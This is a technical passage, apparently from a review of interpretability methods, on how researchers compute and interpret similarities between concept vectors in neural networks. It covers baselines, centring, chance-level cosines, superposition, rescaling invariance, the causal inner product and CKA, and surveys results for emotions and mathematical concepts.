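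The legal queen moves are weak evidence of planning. On an empty board, a queen can reach between 21 and 27 of the other 63 squares, so a decoder that moved the queen to a random square would produce a legal move at least a third of the time. Other pieces on the board would lower that figure, but some legal moves would still appear by chance.

Training a separate decoder for every layer would solve the problem of unfamiliar formats, but a positive result would then be harder to interpret. A powerful decoder could work out a likely next position by itself from a layer that contained only the current board, because the board determines which moves are legal and often gives evidence of which are good. A more convincing test would be to change the part of the activations that seems to represent a planned move and check whether the network then chooses a different one.

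## How is the similarity of two concepts computed, and what does the number depend on?

Comparing two concepts takes only a dot product of their vectors, without the decoder that the chess experiment needs. The result depends on the baseline that researchers subtract, the concepts they include, and which of many equivalent coordinate systems the network uses.

### From examples to a heatmap

To compare a set of concepts, researchers record activations for all the examples at the same layer and, for text, at one token. They compute each concept vector as before, by subtracting a baseline from the concept's average activation, and then take the dot product or cosine of every pair of vectors.

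If h(x) is the activation vector for example x, and concept c has n_c examples, then

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ h(x),  v_c = μ_c − b,  S_ij = v_i · v_j.

Here b is the baseline and S is the similarity matrix, which has one row and one column for each concept. In a heatmap of S, the colour of each cell shows how similar the row's concept is to the column's.

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) followed this procedure for 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups, trees and proof by induction. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. The texts covered the same subfields, difficulty levels and styles for every concept, so that the effects of these would largely cancel out between the averages. The model's instructions were to use the concept without naming it, but 38% of the texts named it anyway. A second model removed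 texts that didn't use the concept. Gangloff recorded the activations at each text's last token, because the hidden state there can depend on the whole text. The baseline was the average of all the concepts' averages.

Suppose a layer of three neurons has these average activations: cat (12, 11, 10), dog (11, 12, 10) and car (10, 10, 13). Their overall average is (11, 11, 11). Subtracting it gives (1, 0, −1) for cat, (0, 1, −1) for dog and (−1, −1, 2) for car, with these dot products:

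| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Car | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Each value on the diagonal is a vector's squared length. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives their cosine, which is 1/2 for cat and dog and −3/√12, or about −0.87, for cat and car.

The dot product of two concept vectors depends partly on their lengths. A concept vector is long if the concept's examples differ from the baseline strongly and in a consistent direction. If the examples differ from it in different directions, they partly cancel out and the vector is shorter. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a short vector that is mostly noise counts as much as a long, consistent one. But a few long vectors can dominate a dot-product heatmap, as the car does here. It is therefore useful to report the lengths next to a heatmap of cosines.

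### What centring removes and what it adds

Without a baseline, the cosine is 0.997 for cat and dog and 0.981 for cat and car. All three averages contain the same large vector (11, 11, 11), which makes the cosines close to 1 even though the averages differ. Subtracting the average of the whole set, as above, is called centring.

Subtracting a single reference concept or set of texts instead can make unrelated concepts look alike, because every concept vector then contains the same −b:

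(a − b) · (c − b) = a · c − a · b − b · c + ‖b‖².

If a, b and c are mutually perpendicular and equally long, only the last term remains. The vectors a − b and c − b then have a cosine of 0.5, although a and c themselves have a cosine of 0.

Gangloff compared several baselines on four language models. With general mathematical texts as the baseline, the average cosine similarity between two concepts ranged from 0.68 to 0.79. With texts on subjects such as cooking and law as the baseline, the average was 0.80 and 0.82 on the two models tested. Centring brought the average to about zero.

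Centring also made related concepts easier to distinguish from unrelated ones. Gangloff scored texts about one mathematical structure on another structure's vector, as a percentage of the score for the second structure's own texts. In one model, with general mathematics as the baseline, texts scored 96% on the vector for a direct generalisation of their structure (as a ring generalises a field) and 86% on the vector for an unrelated structure. After centring, these scores were 76% and −3%.

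But centring also creates negative similarities. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If there are n vectors of the same length L, then

0 = ‖Σ v_i‖² = nL² + Σ v_i · v_j,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different vectors. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, so their average cosine has to be −1/(n − 1). Take three unrelated concepts at (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Their cosines are zero before centring and −0.5 afterwards. With 136 concepts, the average is only −0.007, which is one reason to use a large set.

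A centred similarity therefore depends on the other concepts in the set. If cat and dog are the only two, centring gives (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), with a cosine of −1. Adding car as a third concept changes the cosine to 0.5, although the activations for cat and dog stay the same. So two studies of the same model can report different similarities for the same pair of concepts just because the rest of their concept sets differed.

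### How large a cosine arises by chance?

Even two random directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a short derivation of the typical cosine between them. Take two random vectors u and v of length one in d dimensions, and rotate the coordinates until u is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is now just the first entry of v. The squared entries of v add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each squared entry is 1/d on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

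1/√d.

The chance level is 0.051 for 384 dimensions, or an angle about 3 degrees from a right angle. For 768 dimensions it is 0.036. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three times that value, 0.108, as a threshold, because over 99.7% of random pairs have a similarity smaller than this in absolute value. In the two models that Gangloff studied most, the chance level was about 0.017 and 0.014.

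A cosine of 0.1 can therefore be strong evidence of shared structure in a large model, while 0.5 is weak evidence in the three-neuron example. The cosine z between two random directions in d dimensions has a probability density proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely.

The number of pairs also matters, because a set of 201 concepts has 20,100 pairs, and about 54 of them would exceed the three-times threshold even if all the directions were random.

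The chance level is also higher if the activations don't spread evenly over all the dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same 1/√d rate for vectors whose entries are independent and average zero. Raw activations often violate both conditions. A shared average can push all cosines close to 1, as in the example, and centring removes that average but doesn't make the entries independent. If a layer has 4,096 neurons but nearly all the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, the chance level is about 1/√100 = 0.1 instead of 0.016. It is safer to estimate the chance level by shuffling the examples between concepts and repeating the whole calculation.

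If a text was one of the examples averaged to make a concept vector, comparing the two partly compares the text with itself. Suppose the average covers 50 unrelated vectors of length one in 4,000 dimensions. The dot product of one of them with the average includes 1/50 = 0.02 from the vector itself, while the other 49 together typically contribute about 0.002, positive or negative. Gangloff therefore recalculates the concept vector without a text before scoring that text.

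### Why superposition makes some overlap unavoidable

Superposition can also produce small cosines. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if a layer stores more features than that, some of them have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the minimum total overlap for n feature vectors of length one:

Σ (v_i · v_j)² ≥ n(n − d)/d,

where the sum again runs over all ordered pairs of different vectors.

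The proof uses the similarity matrix, which has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because the vectors span at most d dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal n/d, giving n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum of n(n − d)/d for the off-diagonal entries. The three colours stored in two neurons reach this minimum, since their six ordered pairs each have a squared overlap of 1/4, for a total of 1.5.

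With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap has to be at least 0.0153. Random directions have a typical overlap of 0.0156, so even the best arrangement has only slightly less overlap than a random one. A cosine of 0.015 between two concepts in such a layer is therefore almost no evidence of how they are related.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that tolerating small overlaps makes room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They trained small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions.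 When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of −0.81.

A network can save space by representing two features with opposite directions, which gives them a cosine of −1 whether or not their meanings are opposite. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, this does little harm when the features rarely occur together. A strongly negative cosine may therefore mean only that two concepts seldom appear in the same input.

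Overlap doesn't necessarily affect the network's output either. If only red is active in the three-colour example, the dot products with red, green and blue are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Replacing the negative values with zero gives the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. This method fails when all three colours are equally active, because their vectors add up to (0, 0), the same as when no colour is active.

### Rescaling two tables in opposite ways

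Even a cosine far above the chance level may not reflect anything the model has learned. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, demonstrated this for recommender systems, which can learn one table of vectors for viewers and another for films. The dot product of a viewer and a film predicts how much the viewer will like the film. Multiplying one coordinate of every film by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every viewer by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged, as in this example with two films and two viewers:

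| | Original | First film coordinate × 3 | Second film coordinate × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Film B | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Ann | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 2/3) |
| Ben | (3, −2) | (1, −2) | (3, −2/3) |
| Ann's scores for A and B | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Ben's scores for A and B | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Dot product of A and B | 0 | 8 | −8 |
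| Cosine of A and B | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Cosine of Ann and A | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The three versions recommend the same films to everyone, but the two films look unrelated in one version, similar in another and opposite in the third. Dot products within a table change from version to version, but those between the tables don't. Cosines change both within and between tables, because rescaling changes the lengths of the vectors.

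In general, rescaling by a diagonal matrix of scale factors D replaces the viewer table P with PD and the film table Q with QD⁻¹. The predictions stay the same, since PD(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = PQᵀ, but the dot products between films change from QQᵀ to QD⁻²Qᵀ.

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on how it penalises large values. If the penalty applies to the combined product of the tables, all rescaled versions do equally well. Steck and colleagues show that, when there are as many dimensions as films, one of these versions gives every pair of different films a cosine of zero. If the penalty applies to each table separately, as in the common method of weight decay, training selects one scaling. In the example, a very small penalty of this kind would give the films the vectors (1.73, 1.41) and (1.73, −1.41), whose cosine is 0.2. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosine from this scaling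 is the best measure of similarity in meaning.

In a simulation of 20,000 users choosing from 1,000 items in five groups, different scalings of the same trained model gave very different heatmaps of item similarity, even though none of the scalings was extreme.

Their remedies include training the model with cosines from the start and comparing the predictions instead of the internal vectors. Ann and Ben's scores, (5, 1) for film A and (1, 5) for film B, have a cosine of 0.38 in every version.

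Word embeddings have the same two-table structure. Kenyon-Dean (2019), in *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form*, explains that the popular methods word2vec and GloVe learn two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Training makes the dot product between the two tables approximate

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

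which measures how much more often words i and j occur together than they would by chance. For example, if they occur together ten times as often as expected, the target is log 10, or about 2.3. This objective constrains only the dot products between the tables, but people usually look for similar words by taking cosines within one table.

### Which changes of coordinates leave a deep network intact?

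Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where each layer can have its own scaling. Elhage and colleagues describe the most general case, in which only linear steps use a set of activations. Multiplying those activations by any invertible matrix M and the next weights by M⁻¹ then leaves the model's output unchanged.

Other parts of a network allow fewer changes. After a max(0, x) function, you can reorder the neurons or multiply each by its own positive number without changing the output, as long as you adjust the next weights to compensate, but most rotations would change it. Rescaling single neurons is still enough to change the cosines. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular, but doubling the first neuron's value turns them into (6, 4) and (8, −3), which have a cosine of 0.58.

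In a transformer, attention decides how much each token draws on earlier ones by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. As with the viewers and films, any invertible change to the queries can be offset in the keys, and vice versa. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that what the model computes does not determine the cosine between two keys. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which rules out some changes but still allows different coordinates to be stretched by different amounts. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting stored keys that have high cosines with others. KeyDiff could delete different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs.

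Rescaling queries and keys doesn't change the hidden states that pass from layer to layer, so it doesn't change the cosines between them. Most transformers also divide each hidden state by its size before using it. Unlike a rotation, stretching one coordinate usually changes this size, so the stretch is harder to offset in the next weights. It is therefore safer to compare concepts using hidden states than using queries or keys.

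The effect on the similarities depends on the type of change:

| Change to the activations | Dot products | Cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Same | Same |
| Doubling every coordinate | Four times as large | Same |
| Adding one fixed vector to all activations | Same only after centring | Same only after centring |
| Doubling one coordinate | Usually different | Usually different |

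One objection is that these alternatives are hypothetical, since training produces one set of weights and its cosines are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who draws a more general conclusion should show that the cosines are stable across separate training runs. There is some reason to expect stability, because training favors some equivalent coordinate systems over others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unrelated concepts end up nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

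### The causal inner product

Researchers can choose a similarity measure that doesn't depend on the network's coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed one for the last step of a language model. At that step, the probability of each word in the vocabulary is proportional to exp(λ · γ), where λ is the final hidden state and γ is the word's output vector. Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix A and the hidden states by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves every probability unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine the dot product between two output vectors.

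Park and colleagues start from a requirement about meaning: concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. For example, a word can change from male to female whether it is English or French, as with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A change from English to French and one from English to Russian don't meet this condition, because a word can't make both changes at once. Park and colleagues call a measure that satisfies the requirement a causal inner product, and they estimate it as

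⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. It describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The formula rests on the assumption that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French says little about whether it is male or female.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only four words, with output vectors (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". Changing male to female adds (1, 0), and changing English to French adds (1, 1). The ordinary cosine between these two directions is 0.71. The covariance matrix C of the four vectors has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The causal inner product of the two directions is (1, 0) · C⁻¹(1, 1) = (1, 0) · (0, 4) = 0, so they are perpendicular under that inner product.

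The matrix A cancels out of this calculation, because multiplying the output vectors by A changes C to ACAᵀ:

(Au)ᵀ (ACAᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ C⁻¹ v.

Whitening, an equivalent method, multiplies the output vectors by C^(−1/2) so that they vary equally in all directions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that the ordinary dot product of the whitened vectors is the causal inner product.

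The measure also shows how to change one concept without changing the other. Adding the male-to-female direction (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 1, but it also raises the score of "roi" relative to "king" by 1. Multiplying the direction by C⁻¹ gives (4, −4), which still raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" but leaves that of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. Park and colleagues applied this correction to LLaMA-2. Adding enough of the corrected direction changed the most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

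Park and colleagues acknowledge that a family of inner products satisfies the requirement, and that they have no principle for choosing among them. They also tested the measure only on the final step, so applying it to concept vectors from a middle layer needs further justification.

Another objection is that nearly perpendicular concepts are weak evidence that this is the right measure, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, and whitening can add to the effect. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The changes to LLaMA-2's predictions are better evidence, because they show how the directions affect the model's output.

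### Comparing whole layers with linear CKA

Dot products can also compare two layers, or two networks, with different numbers of neurons. You can't take the dot product of a vector of 3 numbers and one of 512, but each layer gives a similarity matrix of the same size for the same set of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare these matrices by centred kernel alignment (CKA). The linear version is the cosine between the two centred matrices, with each treated as one long list of numbers:

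CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

The rows and columns of K and L can stand for single inputs or for concept averages. Suppose X and Y are the centred activation tables of the two layers, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and the numerator equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other.

Let K be the cat, dog and car matrix from above. We can compare it with a layer of one neuron whose centred outputs are −1 for cat, −1 for dog and 2 for car. Multiplying these outputs in pairs gives the matrix L, with rows (1, 1, −2), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). The products of matching entries in K and L add up to 54. Treated as lists of entries, K and L have lengths √82 and 6, so CKA is 54/(6√82) = 0.99.

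The one-neuron layer doesn't distinguish cats from dogs, yet it scores almost 1 because the car accounts for most of the variation in both layers. A neuron with outputs of 1 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 for car scores only 0.11. A high CKA therefore shows that two layers represent the largest differences between inputs similarly, though they may represent finer ones differently.

CKA stays the same when you rotate a layer's activations or rescale them all by one factor, but it can change when you apply other invertible matrices. Kornblith and colleagues proved that measures that no invertible matrix changes, such as canonical correlation analysis, stop working in wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, an invertible matrix can turn any such set of activations into any other, so these measures give every such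 layer the same score. They also argue that scale carries information, because the activations of networks trained from different random starts vary most along similar directions. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of such networks where earlier measures failed.

Unrelated layers can also score highly if they are wide and there are few inputs. In a wide layer, unrelated activation vectors are nearly perpendicular, so all such layers have about the same similarity matrix after centring. Its diagonal entries share one value, and every other entry is −1/(n − 1) times that value, where n is the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

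CKA also depends on how many neurons carry the same information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicating features or scaling them unequally changes the score. A layer with the car neuron and the cat-versus-dog neuron from the examples above distinguishes exactly the same things as a layer with the car neuron and 100 copies of the cat-versus-dog neuron, but the CKA between the two layers is only 0.34.

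## What have pairwise similarities found in real models?

Real image classifiers represent cats and dogs as more similar to each other than either is to cars, as in the made-up layer of three neurons. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, ran 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and cars through two classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and compared the activations just before the output layer. Both networks showed this ordering with ordinary distance and with cosine distance (1 minus the cosine).

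Some visible differences affect the activations less than this. Ponde and colleagues averaged the activations of one group of photographs and measured how far new photographs departed from that average. Standing cats matched the average for sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. Turkish streets, however, matched the average for Indian streets worse than other Indian streets did. One explanation they offer is that separating cats by pose would have helped the networks little in training. The street photographs came from two datasets, so different cameras may also have contributed to the difference between streets.

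They then compared pairs of topics in two language models, with 100 sentences per topic. They divided the cosine distance between sentences on different topics by the average distance within a topic, so a ratio of 1 means no separation:

| Topics | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
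| Hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as the distinction becomes less clear to people. The evidence for a gradual decline is thin, because BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than computer science and Shakespeare. The tweets all came from one collection about the 2020 US election, while the Shakespeare sentences were famous quotations and the computer science sentences were mostly definitions. Style and vocabulary alone could separate Shakespeare from computer science.

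A model can tell two groups apart even when the ratio is near 1. Suppose the groups differ by 2 in one coordinate, while 100 other coordinates vary randomly with a variance of 1. The typical distance is √200 within a group and √204 between groups, a ratio of 1.01, yet the one coordinate is enough to sort every sentence correctly. Ponde and colleagues likewise say that classification can still be possible without separation.

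### Emotions and human ratings

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, whose weights are public. Claude wrote 205,200 new stories for the replication, covering the same 100 topics for every emotion. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the right emotion, though none of the 300 named it.

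Each emotion vector was the average activation from a story's 50th token onwards, minus the average over all emotions. Hollowell also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, as the original study had done.

Both studies summarised the vectors by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For centred vectors, the matrix of dot products contains all the information this needs. The first two directions roughly matched two scales that psychologists use: valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how agitated or calm it is. Hollowell gives these figures for the two models:

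| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation along the first direction | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variation along the second direction | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The correlations cover the 45 emotions that had human ratings. In Gemma, the match with valence held across layers and for smaller sets of emotions. The match with arousal appeared only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated, even though the correlation is almost the same as Claude's. Sorting the emotions into ten groups gave recognisable families, but about a third of the assignments changed when the algorithm started from a different random seed.

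Other models show a similar pattern. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared six emotions in models that process both images and text, and found that agreement with valence was generally stronger and steadier than agreement with arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that emotions in nearly every layer of Gemma 2 9B formed a V shape familiar from psychology. Neutral emotions lay near the point of the V, with positive emotions along one arm and negative ones along the other.

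### Families among 1,036 concepts

Centred vectors depend on the other concepts in the set, so if most of the other emotions are negative, the vector for "calm" will point largely from unpleasant to pleasant. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, avoided this by subtracting a named opposite, such as coldness from warmth. They chose 1,036 pairs for their relevance to AI safety, and two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Matching stories had the same setting and characters. Each pair gives one vector, and swapping its two sides reverses the sign of all its cosines with other vectors.

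In Qwen3-8B, the vectors closest to warmth versus coldness were empathy versus indifference (0.943), emotional availability versus withdrawal (0.887) and care versus harm (0.850). The median similarity across all 1,035 other vectors was 0.163. Scherbakov and colleagues also computed each vector from separate halves of the stories to estimate sampling error. Even the closest neighbours differed by more than this error, so they were not two estimates of the same direction.

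These cosines are less remarkable than they look next to the chance level for random directions. By one measure, the 1,036 vectors vary as if they were spread evenly over about 10 directions, which raises the chance level to about 1/√10, or 0.31. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore ordinary for two concepts in this set.

The largest shared direction accounts for about 24% of the variation and runs roughly from bad to good. In Llama 3.1 8B, its cosine was 0.90 with the vector for earning versus breaking trust and 0.87 with the vector for collaboration versus sabotage. These two vectors must therefore have a cosine of at least 0.57 with each other, even if all they share is that one side is good and the other bad. To check this interpretation, Scherbakov and colleagues computed a direction from one-star to five-star product reviews, which had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept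 vectors.

A clustering algorithm grouped the vectors and their opposites into 25 families, and the researchers named 15 of them. The average cosine between members was highest for "cooperation and compromise", at 0.71 to 0.76 in the three models compared, and lowest for "creativity and imagination", at 0.35 to 0.38. Random sets of the same size averaged about 0.07. The number of families is less certain, because the paper also reports 30 when each vector was linked to more neighbours.

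Some families spanned categories that the researchers had defined in advance. One, which they called "getting it right", included correct code and valid syntax alongside conscientiousness and reliability. The models may represent all of these as doing a task properly, but the stories may also describe careful programmers and careful people in similar words.

### Mathematics, where definitions fix the relations

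There is no correct answer for how similar warmth and empathy should be, but mathematical concepts have exact definitions, so Gangloff could compare their similarities with known relations between them. The 201 concepts included 101 structures, such as rings and fields, which Gangloff arranged in a graph. An arrow leads from one structure to another if every example of the first is also an example of the second. Every field is a ring, for instance. The distance between two structures is the number of arrows on the shortest path between them, ignoring their direction.

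The main test used 97 structures and four models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Gangloff again scored texts on other structures' vectors, setting the score of a structure's own texts to 100%. Texts averaged 72% to 85% on the vector of a direct generalisation of their structure, and 52% to 59% when the generalisation was two steps away. In one model, the average fell to 42% at three steps and 26% at five. The vectors therefore reflect how close two structures are in the graph.

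Pairwise similarities didn't reliably reflect which structures include which. Gangloff compared pairs of structures linked by inclusion with unlinked pairs the same distance apart, at distances of three steps or more. The linked pair had the higher similarity score in 49% to 55% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, and every confidence interval included the 50% expected by chance.

A dot product can't show which of two concepts includes the other, because a · b always equals b · a. Gangloff's scores can differ by direction because each is divided by the score of the structure's own texts. Suppose the vector for "graph" is (2, 0) and the vector for "tree", a special kind of graph, is (2, 1). Their dot product is 4. Dividing it by the squared length of the "graph" vector, which is 4, gives trees a score of 100% on "graph", while dividing it by the squared length of the "tree" vector,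 which is 5, gives graphs a score of 80% on "tree".

This test therefore mostly depends on whether the more general concept has the shorter vector. The scores differed in the expected direction in 54% to 59% of linked pairs, which again was not reliably above chance.

The models did represent facts about membership. Gangloff trained a linear classifier on a model's hidden states for statements such as "x is a field", then tested it on structures absent from its training. The classifier had to distinguish true statements from near misses, false statements in which the object belonged only to a more general structure. Its AUC, the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one, was about 0.85 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 32 billion.

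The concept vectors failed at this task. In an abelian group, the order of combining two elements doesn't matter. The integers under addition are abelian, but S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, is not. Yet texts about S₃ scored higher on the vector for "abelian group" than texts about the integers did. S₃ is the standard first example of a group in which order matters, so texts about it tend to discuss order. Negation also made little difference, since "the integers are not a field" scored about the same as "the integers are a field". Gangloff concludes that these vectors measure what a text is about, not what is true of its subject.

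The choice of texts and tokens explains much of the failure. Gangloff built another vector from yes-or-no questions by taking the hidden state at the object's name and subtracting the average for objects that don't belong to the structure. This vector separated members from non-members in those questions with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89. Two concept vectors can therefore have a low similarity because of how researchers built them, even when the model represents the relation.

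### How much is shared vocabulary or format?

Gangloff repeated the calculations without a neural network. This control represented each text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to those found in few other texts. A standard method compressed each representation to 512 numbers, so that texts could be similar without sharing exact words. Gangloff then computed concept vectors and scores as before.

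The word statistics did at least as well. They separated texts about a concept from other texts with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the activations in the middle and later layers. Some of that gap came from reading only the last token, since averaging over all tokens raised the models' scores to between 0.95 and 0.97. The word statistics also showed the same decline with distance in the graph, and they too failed to identify inclusion. When Gangloff removed the part of the models' scores that word statistics could predict, what remained no longer fell with distance.

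The similarities are no evidence that the models represent anything about these relations beyond vocabulary. That doesn't mean the models only count words. Texts about related ideas usually share vocabulary, so removing everything that words predict may also remove similarity in meaning. The classifier for true statements is better evidence that the models represent more than vocabulary, because the same classifier failed when Gangloff trained it on word counts.

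Scherbakov and colleagues also tested how much the vectors depend on vocabulary. Word statistics alone distinguished the two sides of a typical pair with an AUC of 0.986. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral ones such as "thing" and "place" and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten still had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, but the vector for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. They conclude that most of the vectors capture the concept and not just its characteristic words. However, the less distinctive words remained, and their small effects can add up. The test also examined vectors one at a time, so it doesn't show whether word counts would produce the same families.

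Hollowell compared emotions using their token embeddings, which are the same for a word in every context. Similar emotions were already close together, the emotion families were visible, and the correlation with human valence ratings was 0.48. The correlation with arousal ratings was 0.18, compared with 0.67 at layer 31. The network's layers therefore improve the correlation with arousal more than the correlation with valence, although arousal is also the less stable of the two.

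The format of the text changes the vectors too. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five ways, for example as plain text or as a chatbot's reply. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors from any two formats had an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.97. The vectors that changed most concerned how a response is written, such as verbosity versus terseness, while the vector for comforting versus tormenting barely changed.

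Changing which model wrote the stories had a larger effect, with a median cosine of about 0.87 between the two writers' vectors. Each writer's vectors still classified the other's stories almost perfectly, so vectors don't need to point in the same direction to classify the same stories well. Comparisons between concepts are therefore safer when the texts share a format and writer.

### Reading a concept and writing its name

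The vectors so far are reading directions, which researchers use to detect a concept in a text. A writing direction is the one that, when added to the hidden state, most raises the model's score for the concept's name. Gangloff estimated writing directions from derivatives averaged over news articles. Their cosines with the reading directions, in two models, were:

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
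|---|---|---|
| Mathematical concepts, range | −0.06 to 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.09 |
| Mathematical concepts, median | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Emotions, average | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Unrelated directions, typical size | 0.017 | 0.014 |

Even for emotions, the reading and writing directions are far from the same, but their cosines are several times the chance level. For mathematical concepts, most of the cosines are close to chance. When a name has more than one token, the writing direction covers only the first token, so Gangloff also compared single-token names. Choosing the writing direction, out of 12, with the highest cosine to a given reading direction found the right emotion 75% of the time in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one. For mathematical concepts, the rates were 36% and 28%. Guessing would be right 8% of the time.

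When the cosine is 0.01 to 0.02, you would have to add 50 to 100 times as much of the reading direction as of the writing direction to raise the name's score by the same amount, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. For emotions, the factor is 11 to 18. Gangloff suggests that an emotional tone affects many of the words that could come next, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word such as "therefore".

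Two concepts can therefore have similar reading directions without having similar effects on what the model writes. How closely similarity and effects match also depends on the concepts and on how researchers build the vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues added their vectors to Qwen3-8B for 20 pairs, and at the highest strength the share of words typical of the target concept rose from 1.87% to 3.99%. Those vectors came from stories about topics such as boundaries and humour, which, like emotions, can affect the wording of a whole text.

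### What stays the same across layers and models

A concept's vector changes from layer to layer, but its similarities to other concepts change much less. Gangloff found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers, and the resemblance faded over about 10 or 11 layers. The matrices of similarities between concepts at different layers had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99.

A rotation has this effect. If a layer turns all the vectors in a plane by 30 degrees, each has a cosine of 0.87 with its old position, but the cosines between concepts stay the same. To test for such a shared change, Gangloff fitted a rotation-like map to three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the rest. The predictions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the actual vectors at the next layer, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 without the map. Vectors made from random sets of texts drifted just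 as much, so the drift isn't specific to concepts. Because of the drift, two concepts have to be compared at the same layer.

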